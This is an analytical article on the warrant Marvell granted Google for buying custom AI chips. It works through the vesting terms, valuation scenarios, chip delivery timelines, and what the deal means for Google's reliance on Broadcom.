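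Google earns shares only on certain Marvell products. A chip qualifies if Marvell developed it for Google under a written contract, has it made and sells it, and if Google can decide whether Marvell may sell it to anyone else. Control over one feature of a chip isn't enough. The companies can also agree in writing to add other products. An appendix lists the chips that qualified on 18 August, but Marvell left it out of the public copy.

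The warrant counts chips that Marvell supplies, so Marvell evidently expects to sell finished products and earn a margin on each one. The "design-services role" that The Next Web described in April would have earned it mostly fees. Marvell may also do some design-only work for Google, but that wouldn't count towards the shares. Google's control over sales fits the April claim that Marvell would design the chips exclusively for Google.

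### How Google earns the shares

Google can buy a share under the warrant only once that share has vested, meaning that Google has met the condition attached to it.

| Shares | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1,360,867 | Time: four nearly equal instalments, on 18 November 2026 and on 18 February, 18 May and 18 August 2027 |
| 57,610,040 | Purchases: 240 tranches, one for each $500 million of qualifying chips |

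Each of the first 239 purchase tranches contains 240,042 shares, and the last one is slightly smaller to make the total come out right:

239 × 240,042 + 240,002 = 57,610,040

Only complete tranches vest, so $999 million of purchases would earn Google one tranche. Purchases count if made between 1 August 2026 and 29 January 2033, the end of Marvell's fiscal 2033. Google then has until August 2033 to use whatever has vested, and the rest lapses.

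Marvell calculates the total from its recognised revenue, after refunds and returns. If Google disagrees, it can ask an independent accounting firm to decide. Purchases by third parties that Google has authorised also count, presumably including those by manufacturers that build servers for Google.

Because the warrant is tied to revenue, the number of chips Google must buy to earn each tranche depends on who buys the memory. At a hypothetical $5,000 per chip, Google would need to buy 100,000 chips. If HBM makes up half the price and Google buys it directly, as it does with MediaTek, Marvell would charge $2,500 per chip and Google would need to buy 200,000. Google would save the markup on the memory but earn half as many shares per chip.

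None of the time-based shares had vested by 31 October 2026, when the first quarter that counts ended, because their first vesting date was 18 November. A purchase tranche could have vested by then, but this was unlikely. Marvell's guidance for the quarter implied data-centre revenue of at least $2.6 billion. If custom chips made up a quarter of that, as in the previous fiscal year, they brought in about $650 million from all customers, and Google would have had to account for more than three quarters of those sales for a tranche to vest. Custom chips' share of revenue may have been higher, since Murphy expected their sales to rise sharply in the second half of the year, but Marvell has other large customers for them.

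### A ceiling of $120 billion

For all 240 tranches to vest, Google would have to buy $120 billion of qualifying chips, or about $18.5 billion a year over the six and a half years in which purchases count. That annual figure is more than twice Marvell's revenue in its last full fiscal year and more than twice the high end of Omdia's estimate of Google's 2024 TPU spending. Even with the growth in TPU spending since 2024, it would be a huge sum for the chips around the TPU.

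Google hasn't ordered anything close to $120 billion. Marvell's notice calls the purchases "discretionary", and the warrant doesn't oblige Google to buy any chips or shares. The secret agreement could contain a minimum order, but "discretionary" suggests that any minimum doesn't cover the purchases that earn shares. Google stops earning shares once its purchases reach $120 billion, and it could stop buying long before then.

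| Google's total purchases | Average per year | Tranches | Shares vested, including time-based | Relative to Marvell's shares in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 20 | 6.2 million | 0.7% |
| $30 billion | $4.6 billion | 60 | 15.8 million | 1.8% |
| $60 billion | $9.2 billion | 120 | 30.2 million | 3.4% |
| $120 billion | $18.5 billion | 240 | 59.0 million | 6.7% |

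The top row roughly matches what the April report would imply. If Google bought two million memory processing units at a hypothetical $5,000 each, it would spend $10 billion and earn a twelfth of the purchase-based shares. To reach the bottom row with the same two million units, it would have to pay $60,000 each. Full vesting therefore requires several successful products over several generations.

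In August, Ben Reitzis of Melius Research pointed out to Murphy that $18 billion a year was like adding another Marvell, at the size the company expects to reach in fiscal 2028. Murphy replied that "your math is not wrong", but said the full amount assumed that every programme reached its maximum. He also said that Marvell's forecasts up to fiscal 2028 already included revenue from the programmes under the warrant. Adding $18.5 billion a year to those forecasts would therefore count some sales twice.

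### What is a tranche worth to Google?

A vested tranche works like a rebate on the $500 million that Google spent to earn it. If S is Marvell's share price on the day Google exercises the warrant,

exercise value = 240,042 × (S − $206.58), or zero if S is below $206.58

Marvell's stock closed at $216.62 on 28 August (Google Finance, *Marvell Technology Inc*). At that price Google would gain $10.04 per share, or $2.4 million on the tranche, which is a rebate of 0.5%.

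| Marvell's share price | Exercise value of one tranche | Rebate on $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $153.67 (close on 1 December 2026) | $0 | 0% |
| $216.62 (close on 28 August) | $2.4 million | 0.5% |
| $241.45 (close on 27 August) | $8.4 million | 1.7% |
| $329.88 (highest in the year to 28 August) | $29.6 million | 5.9% |
| $413.16 (twice the exercise price) | $49.6 million | 9.9% |

Each $20.83 that Marvell's share price rises above $206.58 adds one percentage point to the rebate. In the previous section's example, cutting Broadcom's margin from 60% to 55% lowered the price of a chip by 11%. Marvell's shares would have to reach about $438, nearly three times their price on 1 December, for the warrant to save Google as much. A supplier's ordinary price therefore matters much more to Google than the warrant, unless Marvell's shares do extremely well.

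The rebate is also very sensitive to small moves in Marvell's share price. The shares fell 10% on 28 August, the day after Murphy's remarks, because investors were worried about how much the Google deal would bring in and when, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell shares slide as concerns over timing of Google AI deal revenue* (2026). That fall reduced the value of Google's own rebate by cutting the exercise value of a tranche by 71%.

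News stories often put the deal at $12.2 billion, and SiliconANGLE described the shares as being worth that much. The figure is what Google would pay to buy all 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. At the 28 August share price, Google's gain on the warrant would have been $592 million if all of it had vested.

Google doesn't have to pay cash. It can take fewer shares instead, according to this formula:

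shares received = vested shares × (P − $206.58) ÷ P

P is the average share price over the previous 30 trading days. If P were $216.62, Google would give up its right to buy 240,042 shares and receive about 11,126 shares without paying cash, worth the same $2.4 million. If the average is above $206.58 when the warrant expires, this exchange happens automatically for all vested shares.

### Why a warrant with no exercise value still has value

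On 1 December, Marvell shares cost $52.91 less on the stock exchange than under the warrant, so there was no financial reason to exercise it. The price hadn't recovered much a few days later. InTickers' *Marvell Technology, Inc. (MRVL) Stock Analysis*, dated 4 December, lists $161.45.

But Google can wait until August 2033, and it loses nothing if the shares stay low. Suppose the shares have a one-in-four chance of being at $329.88 by then, and otherwise end below $206.58. A vested tranche would be worth $29.6 million in the first case and nothing in the second, which averages to $7.4 million, or 1.5% of the $500 million.

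Traders usually price such rights with the Black–Scholes formula, which accounts for the whole range of possible share prices. It requires an assumption about volatility, or how much the share price tends to move in a year. Marvell's is high, since its shares traded between $61.44 and $329.88 in the year to 28 August. With the 1 December price, a volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives about $85 per share. A vested tranche would be worth about $20 million, or 4% of the purchases. With a volatility of 40%, it would be worth about $14 million, or just under 3%.

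These estimates are rough, and Google can't sell the warrant for cash because it may transfer it only to its own affiliates. It has to wait for the shares to rise and then exercise. An unvested tranche is worth even less, because Google must first buy another $500 million of Marvell's chips. The estimates show why Google would rarely exercise early. At $216.62 it would collect $2.4 million and give up years in which the shares might rise much further.

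Some customers have received better terms. Google gains only the amount by which Marvell's share price exceeds $206.58. Meta has a warrant from one of its suppliers, issued under a purchase agreement dated 23 February 2026, with an exercise price of one cent, so each vested share is worth almost the full share price to Meta. On Meta's terms, one of Google's tranches would have been worth $37 million on 1 December instead of nothing.

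Marvell had used warrants this way before. Futurum's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* reports that Marvell extended a warrant for Amazon's cloud business to cover Photonic Fabric, its optical link to shared memory. When Marvell issued Google's warrant, its other outstanding warrants covered 5.2 million shares, less than a tenth as many as Google's.

The companies treat the warrant as a price cut in their bookkeeping. For tax purposes, they count Google's first payments for chips, up to the value of the warrant, as payment for the warrant, which reduces what Google has officially paid for the chips. The warrant also allows for Marvell deducting part of the warrant's value from its reported revenue. If Google pays $500 million and Marvell deducts $10 million, Marvell reports $490 million in revenue, but Google still earns the full tranche.

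This discount appeals to Marvell because it requires no cash. Marvell's shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company each time Google exercises the warrant. The full warrant equals 6.7% of the 876.9 million shares Marvell had outstanding in August, or 6.3% once the new shares are issued, so LaPedus's figure of 7.7% for Google's potential stake is too high. Google can't exercise the warrant if that would take its holding above 4.999%, unless it changes the limit with 61 days' notice. It has no vote and receives no dividends on shares it hasn't yet bought.

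Murphy said the warrant aligns the two companies' interests, and it does to some extent, since Google gains if its orders help push up Marvell's shares. But at the December price, a Google purchasing manager choosing between Marvell and a cheaper supplier would have little reason to give the warrant much weight.

### Do the signed chips match the April report?

Two of the five types resemble the chips Liu described in April, but neither the notice nor the warrant mentions a memory processing unit or a new TPU.

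| Reported in April | Closest type in the agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory processing unit to work alongside TPUs | Near-memory compute | The name, the design and the quantity of nearly two million |
| New TPU for running models | AI inference accelerators | Any statement that the chip is a TPU |
| Nothing | Storage, network and memory interface controllers | |

The memory unit is a better match. Marvell lists near-memory compute, which processes data, separately from memory interface controllers, which mainly connect memory to a processor. A "memory processing unit" fits more naturally under near-memory compute. If the reported unit is actually an LPU, as some analysts believe, it would count as an inference accelerator instead, and both of Liu's chips could be the same type.

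It is less clear whether the deal covers the new TPU. A chip that "attaches" to the TPU ecosystem sounds like one that works beside a TPU, and Murphy presented the deal as proof of demand for what Marvell calls XPU attach, the custom chips around a main processor. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan used the same term for all the Google revenue. Tom O'Malley of Barclays, however, treated the inference accelerator as separate from the attached chips and asked how much each would contribute. Murphy confirmed that inference accelerators were included but wouldn't single out any product. The phrase "TPU ecosystem" is loose enough that it could cover a new TPU, but it is weak evidence that the deal includes one.

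JPMorgan's analysts wrote in April that Marvell was discussing an LPU and networking support with Google, and both would fit the signed scope. Granite Redux, the two companies' earlier project, was probably a network chip. Murphy said the warrant includes programmes from past years, so a successor to Granite Redux could be among them, though no source has reported this.

The memory interface controllers may be more important than the April coverage suggests. Murphy said on the call that several large cloud companies were deploying CXL, the standard for connecting extra memory, in "extremely high volumes", partly because memory is scarce. Murphy didn't say whether Google was one of them. If it is, these simpler chips could earn Google a good part of its shares before any new processor is ready.

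Kestrel, a custom product, is the only product named in the public documents. Google may not transfer the time-based part of the warrant, or sell the shares it buys with it, until 10 November 2027 or Kestrel's launch, whichever comes first. The launch is the day Google finishes testing and approving Kestrel's final production version. Marvell doesn't explain what Kestrel is, but the clause would be pointless unless both companies thought it could launch before November 2027. The memory unit in the April report would probably not be ready by then, given its reported schedule, so Kestrel is more likely to be one of the older programmes Murphy mentioned.

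## Can Marvell deliver the chips, and when?

Google may approve Kestrel by November 2027, but the two chips in the April report would probably take longer. They also resemble Marvell's publicly known chips less than the simpler controllers in the agreement do.

### What Marvell has built before

By mid-2025, Marvell had a custom AI processor in high-volume production for a large American cloud company. It planned a 3-nanometre successor for 2026 and was developing a processor for a second customer, according to Futurum Group's *Marvell Q1 FY 2026 Results Driven by Custom Silicon and Data*. Marvell doesn't usually name such customers, but analysts generally take these two to be Amazon, whose AI chips are called Trainium, and Microsoft, whose chips are called Maia.

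The successor seems to have arrived roughly on time. In December 2025, Marvell told investors it had orders for the customer's new generation of chip covering all of the next fiscal year, according to notes by the investment site Dolphin Research. In August 2026, Marvell's finance chief, Dan Durn, said a steep rise in custom chip sales would lower the company's gross margin that autumn, which fits a new chip shipping in quantity. Marvell doesn't publish sales by chip, so the evidence is indirect.

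| Type in the Google agreement | Marvell's closest experience | What would be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Storage controllers | Bravera drive controllers | Little, apart from Google's own requirements |
| Network interface controllers | Granite Redux and custom network chips for other customers | Possibly a new factory process |
| Memory interface controllers | Structera X and other CXL chips | Very high volumes |
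| Near-memory compute | Structera A | Reading a large cache many times faster |
| AI inference accelerators | Processors for other cloud companies, and reportedly Groq's first chip | Fitting Google's software and network |

The Groq work would be useful if the memory unit is an LPU, but Groq's first chip used an old 14-nanometre process. Marvell has since developed its own SRAM for 2-nanometre chips. The company advertises savings in area and power, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) J.P. Morgan CES Fireside Chat summary*. More compact SRAM would reduce the number of chips an LPU system needs.

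### A small business with a few big customers

Marvell's custom chip sales doubled to about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January, according to AllMind's *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Borecraft's *Marvell wants the XPU socket and everything attached to it* counts 18 active custom programmes, a dozen of them at the four largest American cloud companies. If Google bought two million memory units over two years at a hypothetical $5,000 each, that chip alone would bring in $5 billion a year, more than three times Marvell's total custom chip sales in fiscal 2026.

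Marvell's custom chip business can shrink quickly if one customer gives its next generation of chips to another supplier. In May 2025, a rumour spread that Broadcom would take over Marvell's most important custom chip. Marvell rejected it but said customers were likely to use several suppliers, according to Must Charts' *Marvell Technology · Earnings Call Deep-Read* (2026), an unsigned Korean summary of Marvell's earnings calls. The summary is a weak source for the rumour, but the worry is reasonable because Google is adding Marvell alongside Broadcom and MediaTek, and Amazon or Microsoft could also add one of Marvell's rivals.

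Marvell answered in December that it had the orders for the new generation and expected no gap in revenue between the old chip and its replacement. Those orders don't show who will get the generation after that, because a customer can keep buying a chip from Marvell while developing its successor elsewhere.

The more practical concern for Google is whether Marvell has enough experienced engineers, since Marvell is also preparing a large processor for another cloud company. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America put that processor's first-year revenue at $600 million to $700 million, and Murphy called it probably one of Marvell's largest opportunities. Arya described the customer as just getting started on its own processors, so it can't be Google. Marvell would have to bring that chip into volume production during 2027, when the memory unit might be close to tape-out.

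### From finished design to working racks

After tape-out, a factory typically needs three to five months to make the first wafers of an advanced chip. Engineers then package a few samples, switch them on and look for faults that their simulations missed.

How long a correction takes depends on where the fault is. The factory adds a chip's wiring last, so a design partner can ask it to hold back some half-finished wafers before that step. If the fault is in the wiring, the factory can complete those wafers with a few new masks, and corrected samples may arrive in about two months. A fault in the transistors usually requires a full new set of masks and another three to five months.

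The partner then qualifies the chips by running samples hot and at high voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours, to check whether they will last for years. Google would also test the chips in its own servers. A memory unit that computed attention would need especially thorough tests, because the TPU would wait for it in every layer of the model. Google couldn't complete those tests without the matching TPU.

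Finally, the partner orders production wafers, which take several more months. It can save that time by ordering them before qualification ends, but it may have to scrap the wafers if the tests reveal a serious fault.

As a rough check, investors expect MediaTek's next TPU to take about a year from first tape-out to shipment, with two tape-outs.

### An early and a late case for the memory unit

Google and Marvell reportedly hoped to finish the memory unit's design as soon as 2027. They have published no timetable, so the dates below are assumptions. In the early case, the chip tapes out in March 2027, needs no new masks, and Marvell orders production wafers before Google finishes testing. In the late case, tape-out slips to December, the first samples have a serious fault, and Marvell waits for Google's approval before ordering production wafers.

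| Step | Early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| First tape-out | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| First samples | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| Second tape-out | None | August 2028 |
| Corrected samples | None | January 2029 |
| Google approves the chip | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| First volume shipments | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| Marvell's fiscal year at that point | 2029 | 2030 |

The two cases are 22 months apart. The later tape-out accounts for nine of those months, and the second tape-out, including the wait for new samples, accounts for another eight. The chips could arrive even later than in the late case, because 2027 was the earliest date the companies had in mind for the design.

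A date between the two is more likely. Hock Tan's boast that Broadcom delivers TPUs without a respin suggests that respins aren't rare, and Marvell would be making a new kind of chip for a TPU it hasn't worked on. If the chip taped out in mid-2027 and needed one wiring correction, volume shipments would begin around the autumn of 2028. Google would then need several more quarters to install hundreds of thousands of units.

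A late chip would also have to work under different conditions from those it was designed for. Google releases a new TPU every year, so a memory unit that arrived in December 2029 would probably have missed at least one generation. It would then need a link that also works with newer TPUs, and Google's models might have much smaller caches by then.

### What Marvell has told investors

Marvell's forecasts rose quickly during 2026. The December 2025 figure comes from Futurum and the October figure from KSL's *Marvell raises 2028 revenue forecast on strong AI data center demand* (2026).

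| Date of forecast | Fiscal 2027 revenue | Fiscal 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about $10 billion | No dollar figure |
| May 2026 | $11.5 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 27 August 2026 | about $12 billion | about $18 billion |
| 6 October 2026 | No new figure | about $20 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | about $12.2 billion | more than $22 billion |

The last fiscal 2027 figure is the sum of Marvell's results for the first three quarters and its forecast for the fourth. Sales reached $3.16 billion in the third quarter, which ended on 31 October, and Marvell expects $3.9 billion in the fourth, give or take 5%, according to Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026).

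These increases are weak evidence about the Google chips. On the August call, Murphy said that the forecasts through fiscal 2028 already included the agreement, but that its big effect would start in fiscal 2029. He attributed most of the $1.5 billion added to the fiscal 2028 forecast that day to optical links and network switches, and a smaller part to custom chips. On 1 December, Marvell also mentioned a new custom chip customer but didn't name it, so the announcement isn't evidence of progress with Google.

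Murphy said that programmes already in development or just starting production would contribute much more in fiscal 2029. That timing fits the early case for the memory unit, in which the first volume shipments fall at the very start of fiscal 2029. It fits equally well with growth from network chips and CXL controllers, and the programmes Murphy described are more likely to be these older, simpler products.

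Marvell expects more than $10 billion in revenue from custom chips in fiscal 2029. It confirmed that target in May when an analyst asked about the implied jump from a little over $4 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Dolphin Research. Revenue would have to grow 88% a year to go from $1.5 billion to $10 billion in three years. Murphy said in August that Marvell had given investors similar figures as early as 2024, so the target doesn't depend entirely on the agreement signed in July. He added that the agreement greatly increased the opportunity, "with some of that potentially starting in 29".

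The $120 billion ceiling is far above Marvell's earlier forecasts for attached chips. In June 2026, Marvell projected $3 billion from these chips by 2028, mainly from CXL and custom network chips, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) 2026 Evercore Global TMT Conference summary* (2026). That was a fifth of a market Marvell estimated at about $15 billion, Dolphin Research reports. The ceiling averages $18.5 billion a year from Google alone, more than Marvell's estimate of the entire market in 2028. If Google spent $3 billion by January 2028, it would have to spend $23.4 billion in each of the following five years to reach the ceiling.

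At its investor day on 6 October, Marvell forecast revenue of $70 billion to $90 billion for fiscal 2031, while analysts had expected about $47 billion. To reach the middle of that range from $22 billion in fiscal 2028, its revenue would have to grow 54% a year for three years. The range is $20 billion wide, more than Google's average yearly spending at the ceiling, so the target doesn't show how much Marvell expects Google to buy.

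An acquisition will also take up Marvell managers' time while the memory unit is in development or testing. In November, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers for optical networks, for $115 billion, about 85% of Marvell's own stock-market value on 1 December. Reuters reports that Marvell now hopes to complete the purchase by the end of 2027, earlier than first planned. Marvell is paying in shares, so the deal needn't use up the cash for chip production.

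### Memory, packaging and factory space

Marvell expects to pay suppliers about $1 billion in advance during fiscal 2027 to reserve capacity, and will deduct the money from later purchases. Quartr reports that Marvell has arranged access to critical parts and capacity through 2030. That doesn't guarantee enough supply for every product, and in August Murphy still described supply constraints as "pervasive" across the industry.

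Marvell could probably afford to make the memory unit. Suppose again that it sells two million units for $10 billion over two years, at a hypothetical gross margin of 45%. Production would cost $2.75 billion a year. If Marvell had to pay for half a year's production before Google paid for the chips, it would have about $1.4 billion tied up, roughly as much as its inventory at the end of July. Its operations generated $606 million of cash that quarter, so the sum is large but manageable.

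Memory could be harder to obtain than funding. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a companion chip would need about five HBM4 stacks to match Ironwood's bandwidth. Two million units would then need 10 million stacks, enough for 1.25 million TPU 8i chips. Google would have to decide whether the memory would be more useful in companion chips or in additional TPUs, and during a shortage it might well choose the TPUs.

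Packaging is a similar problem. If MediaTek's first booking of 20,000 CoWoS wafers covers the 400,000 or so TPUs that Counterpoint Research expects it to ship in 2026, one wafer yields about 20 packages. Two million memory units with packages of similar size would need 100,000 wafers, five times that booking, though smaller packages would need fewer.

Other designs would avoid some of these shortages. An LPU could do without HBM, but it would need a much larger area of advanced silicon to hold the same amount of data. CXL controllers work with ordinary memory modules, and Murphy says the shortage that could delay an HBM-based chip is helping sales of the controllers.

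### The reported Intel chip and the late TPU

One Google chip may avoid the queue at TSMC. *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) reported on 3 June that Marvell would design a network chip for Google and that Intel would make it with its 18A process or the related 18AP. Mass production would start by the end of 2027, and the chip would work with Humufish, MediaTek's next TPU.

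A tipster on social media relayed the report from Funda AI, a research firm. The agreement Marvell disclosed in August covers network interface controllers, which makes this kind of chip more plausible but doesn't confirm the factory, the date or the link to Humufish. The reported date would also suit Kestrel, since Marvell could start mass production soon after Google approved it, but nothing public connects the two.

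Using Intel would also carry risk. Marvell would have to adapt its SerDes and other circuits to Intel's process and prove them on test chips. If a problem appeared late, Marvell couldn't send the same layout to TSMC, because a layout for one company's process doesn't work in the other's factory.

A delay at Google could also delay Marvell's chips. On 19 October, Insider Monkey's *Google’s Next AI Chip Is Running Late. Why Marvell May Be Fine* reported that Google's next TPU was facing delays. The broker GF Securities still considered Marvell well placed in Google's supply chain over the medium and long term. That seems reasonable for storage controllers and CXL chips, which Google can use with other servers. A network chip made for Humufish would be more at risk of delay if Humufish is the late TPU.

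A chip that works only with a new TPU can't ship in volume until both are ready. If the memory unit were ready in February 2028 but its TPU arrived six months late, Marvell would have to wait until August to ship in volume. If the memory unit weren't ready until December 2029, the TPU's delay would make no difference.

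## Has Google become less dependent on Broadcom?

Google will probably buy more from Broadcom in 2027 than in 2026, even though other companies are taking a larger share of its custom chip work. A company can depend on a supplier because it buys a lot from them, buys little from anyone else, or has no one else who could take over the work. One kind of dependence can increase while another decreases.

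### Amount, share and alternatives

The amount and the share are linked by simple arithmetic:

purchases from Broadcom = total spending on custom chips × Broadcom's share

The third kind of dependence concerns what would happen if Google wanted to leave Broadcom. That would depend on how much of Broadcom's work other companies could take over in the next chip generation. The figures below are hypothetical.

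| | Today | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's total spending on custom chips | $20 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Purchases from Broadcom | $19 billion | $39 billion | $57 billion |
| Broadcom's share | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| Broadcom work that rivals could take over | $1 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| The same as a percentage of purchases from Broadcom | 5% | 8% | 53% |

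In Future A, Google has spread its orders across more suppliers, but it buys twice as much from Broadcom as it does today and could move hardly any of that elsewhere because its other partners have no spare capacity. In Future B, Google still buys nearly everything from Broadcom, but a rival has a proven design and reserved manufacturing capacity. If Broadcom raised its prices, Google would be much better off in Future B, even though Broadcom's share of its orders has not fallen.

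A falling share also doesn't have to hurt Broadcom. If the share drops from 95% to 65%, Google will still buy more from Broadcom as long as Google's total spending grows by more than about 46%.

### What Google has promised Broadcom

On 6 April 2026, thirteen days before The Information's report on Marvell, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a filing. Under a Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply custom chips for Google's future TPU generations. Under a Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031".

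News reports usually merged the two agreements. CGTN's *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026), for example, describes a single agreement for chips and other components through 2031. In Broadcom's wording, the date most naturally applies to the components, and "up to" allows for an earlier end. The filing gives no separate end date for the TPU agreement, so Broadcom is less certain to still be making TPUs in 2031 than the headlines suggest.

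The companies didn't disclose the financial terms. On Broadcom's June earnings call, Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies asked whether the agreement guaranteed Broadcom a fixed amount or a share of Google's business. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, answered that Google's commitment was "a very substantial dollar amount", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. That commitment is firmer than the one Marvell disclosed in August, because Google can choose whether to make the purchases that earn it Marvell shares.

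A commitment in dollars protects Broadcom's sales but not its share of Google's chip spending. If Google had promised to spend $30 billion a year, for example, that would be 75% of a $40 billion chip budget but only 38% of an $80 billion one.

SiliconANGLE reported that in September Tan expected to ship Google "tens of billions of dollars worth of processors" every year for the next several years. Even $20 billion a year would be more than twice Omdia's highest estimate of what Google spent on its TPU programme in 2024. Unless Tan's forecast is badly wrong, Google depends on Broadcom more than it used to, measured by how much it buys.

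### How much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google?

Broadcom's total AI sales are a poor measure of Google's reliance on the company, though many articles use them as one. In September, Broadcom reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for its latest quarter. It expects about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, which ends around the start of November 2027. Constellation Research puts Broadcom's forecast for the final quarter of fiscal 2026 at $21.7 billion. Added to the latest quarter and about $19 billion in the first half, that would bring fiscal 2026 to roughly $57 billion.

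Part of this revenue comes from TPUs that Broadcom sells to Anthropic. The Next Web cites an estimate by the bank Mizuho that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Google and Anthropic together in 2026, and $42 billion in 2027. But Anthropic's two rack orders add up to $21 billion, so The Next Web probably misdescribed an estimate for Anthropic only. If so, Anthropic would account for more than a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2026.

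Anthropic's orders are also growing. Broadcom said in an April filing that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU computing power from 2027. Tan put the figure at five gigawatts in June and didn't explain the difference. OpenAI has a contract for 1.3 gigawatts of its own Broadcom-designed chips in 2027, and Meta's first gigawatt should start shipping in the second half of that year.

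By a rough calculation, little of the expected growth needs to come from Google. Broadcom's AI revenue would rise by about $58 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2027. If Mizuho's figures are for Anthropic, Anthropic would account for $21 billion of that. Its 2026 orders work out to about $20 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate OpenAI would add another $26 billion. But those orders were for whole racks, and Broadcom told analysts in June that it now sells only chips. At half the rate, OpenAI would add $13 billion.

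| Source of growth, fiscal 2026 to 2027 | Higher estimate for OpenAI | Lower estimate for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| OpenAI | $26 billion | $13 billion |
| Google, Meta and everyone else | $11 billion | $24 billion |
| Total | $58 billion | $58 billion |

Broadcom could therefore double its AI sales with fairly modest growth at Google. Networking, which made up almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter reported in June, complicates the comparison further because Broadcom sells networking chips to many companies that have nothing to do with TPUs.

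The TPUs that Anthropic buys also make it harder for Google to leave Broadcom, though they don't show how much Google itself buys. They use Google's designs, and Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic after Anthropic committed to several gigawatts of TPUs, according to 郑. If Google fell out with Broadcom, it would also put at risk the chip supply of a company in which it has a large stake.

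### Is Broadcom's share of TPUs shrinking?

It has, though most of the evidence is forecasts. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) reported on 5 June that Tan had admitted to gradually losing part of Google's TPU work, citing the investment bank Macquarie. Tan's words in the transcript are milder. He said Broadcom would like to win every design but that, with Google's need for computing power growing so fast, "we fully expect that there'll be some diversity of sources". He accepted that rivals would win some future designs, but did not say how many or whether Broadcom had lost any existing orders.

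Analysts at the time expected Broadcom's share of TPU revenue to fall from about 95% in 2026 to 80% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, the same percentages as in Future A. If Google's spending on TPUs doubled between 2026 and 2028, Broadcom's TPU revenue would still rise by 37%.

The newest evidence is a supplier survey by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities. On 20 November, Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i family by about a million chips, or roughly 20%, according to 东方财富网's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). Google would also take more of the TPU 8t family from MediaTek, but the details weren't settled.

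Kuo's figures imply about 5 million Broadcom chips before the cut and 4 million after it. Based on Morgan Stanley's estimate of 6 million TPUs for 2027, Broadcom's share would have been 83% before the cut. It would drop to 67% if MediaTek made up the whole million, or to 80% if MediaTek added none. These shares are rough because the two estimates come from different analysts and may not count the same models.

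At the $12,500 per Broadcom TPU used earlier, a million fewer chips would mean $12.5 billion less in sales for Broadcom, or 11% of its AI forecast for fiscal 2027. The loss could be larger because most of the cut falls on TPU 8i Max, the more expensive version. But the remaining 4 million chips would be worth $50 billion at the same price, which fits Tan's "tens of billions".

Kuo links the change to Google's decision to give research on its most advanced models priority for computing power while supplies are tight. That research needs training chips, and the training chip is MediaTek's. Broadcom's share therefore depends partly on how Google divides its computing power between training and inference. If Google later needed more inference chips, Broadcom's share could rise again even if Google's policy toward Broadcom stayed the same.

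Packaging figures show no sign that Broadcom was losing ground in 2026. TrendForce's Gong Mingde expected Broadcom's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to rise from 13% to 22%, which would give Broadcom 69% more packaging even if TSMC added no capacity. Gong also expected Google's shipments of its own AI chips to grow by 70% to 80% in 2026, so Broadcom's packaging seems to have grown at least about as fast as Google's needs. The two growth rates aren't exactly comparable, because newer chips take up more space in a package and Broadcom has other customers.

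Gong estimated that Google's own chips would go into about 70% of its AI servers in 2026, compared with about 40% at Amazon. Relying more on TPUs reduces Google's need for Nvidia but increases its need for a partner to turn its designs into chips, which in 2026 was still overwhelmingly Broadcom.

### Which of Marvell's chips compete with Broadcom's?

The Marvell agreement is broad, but most of it covers chips around the TPU. Only some of them would take work from Broadcom.

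| Type in the Marvell agreement | Effect on Broadcom |
|---|---|
| AI inference accelerators | Direct competition if the chip succeeds TPU 8i or takes over some of its jobs |
| Network interface controllers | Possible competition, depending on which networking parts Broadcom supplies |
| Near-memory compute | Indirect, if Google then needs fewer TPUs |
| Storage and memory interface controllers | Probably little effect on TPU orders |

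Broadcom's share of Google's chip spending depends on which chips are counted. Suppose Google buys $40 billion worth of TPUs a year, $32 billion of them from Broadcom, which gives Broadcom an 80% share. If Google then also buys $5 billion worth of storage and memory controllers from Marvell, Broadcom's share of all Google's custom chips falls to 71%, even though Broadcom hasn't lost any orders.

Near-memory chips could reduce Broadcom's sales without changing its share of TPUs. If pairing them with TPUs let each TPU serve 25% more users, Google could handle the same traffic with 20% fewer TPUs. But while Google is turning away cloud customers for lack of computing power, it would more likely keep buying as many TPUs as it can get and serve more people. The drop in Broadcom's sales would matter only once supply had caught up with demand.

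Marvell expects the agreement to have no big effect before 2028, so the agreement can't explain a fall in Broadcom's share in 2026 or 2027. Any shift away from Broadcom on TPUs in those years will mostly be due to MediaTek.

### What the share prices showed

On 19 August, when Marvell disclosed the agreement, its shares rose 9.85% and Broadcom's fell 4.61%, according to 郑. The moves were much larger than those after the April report, as one would expect, since that report was only about talks and Marvell had now signed an agreement.

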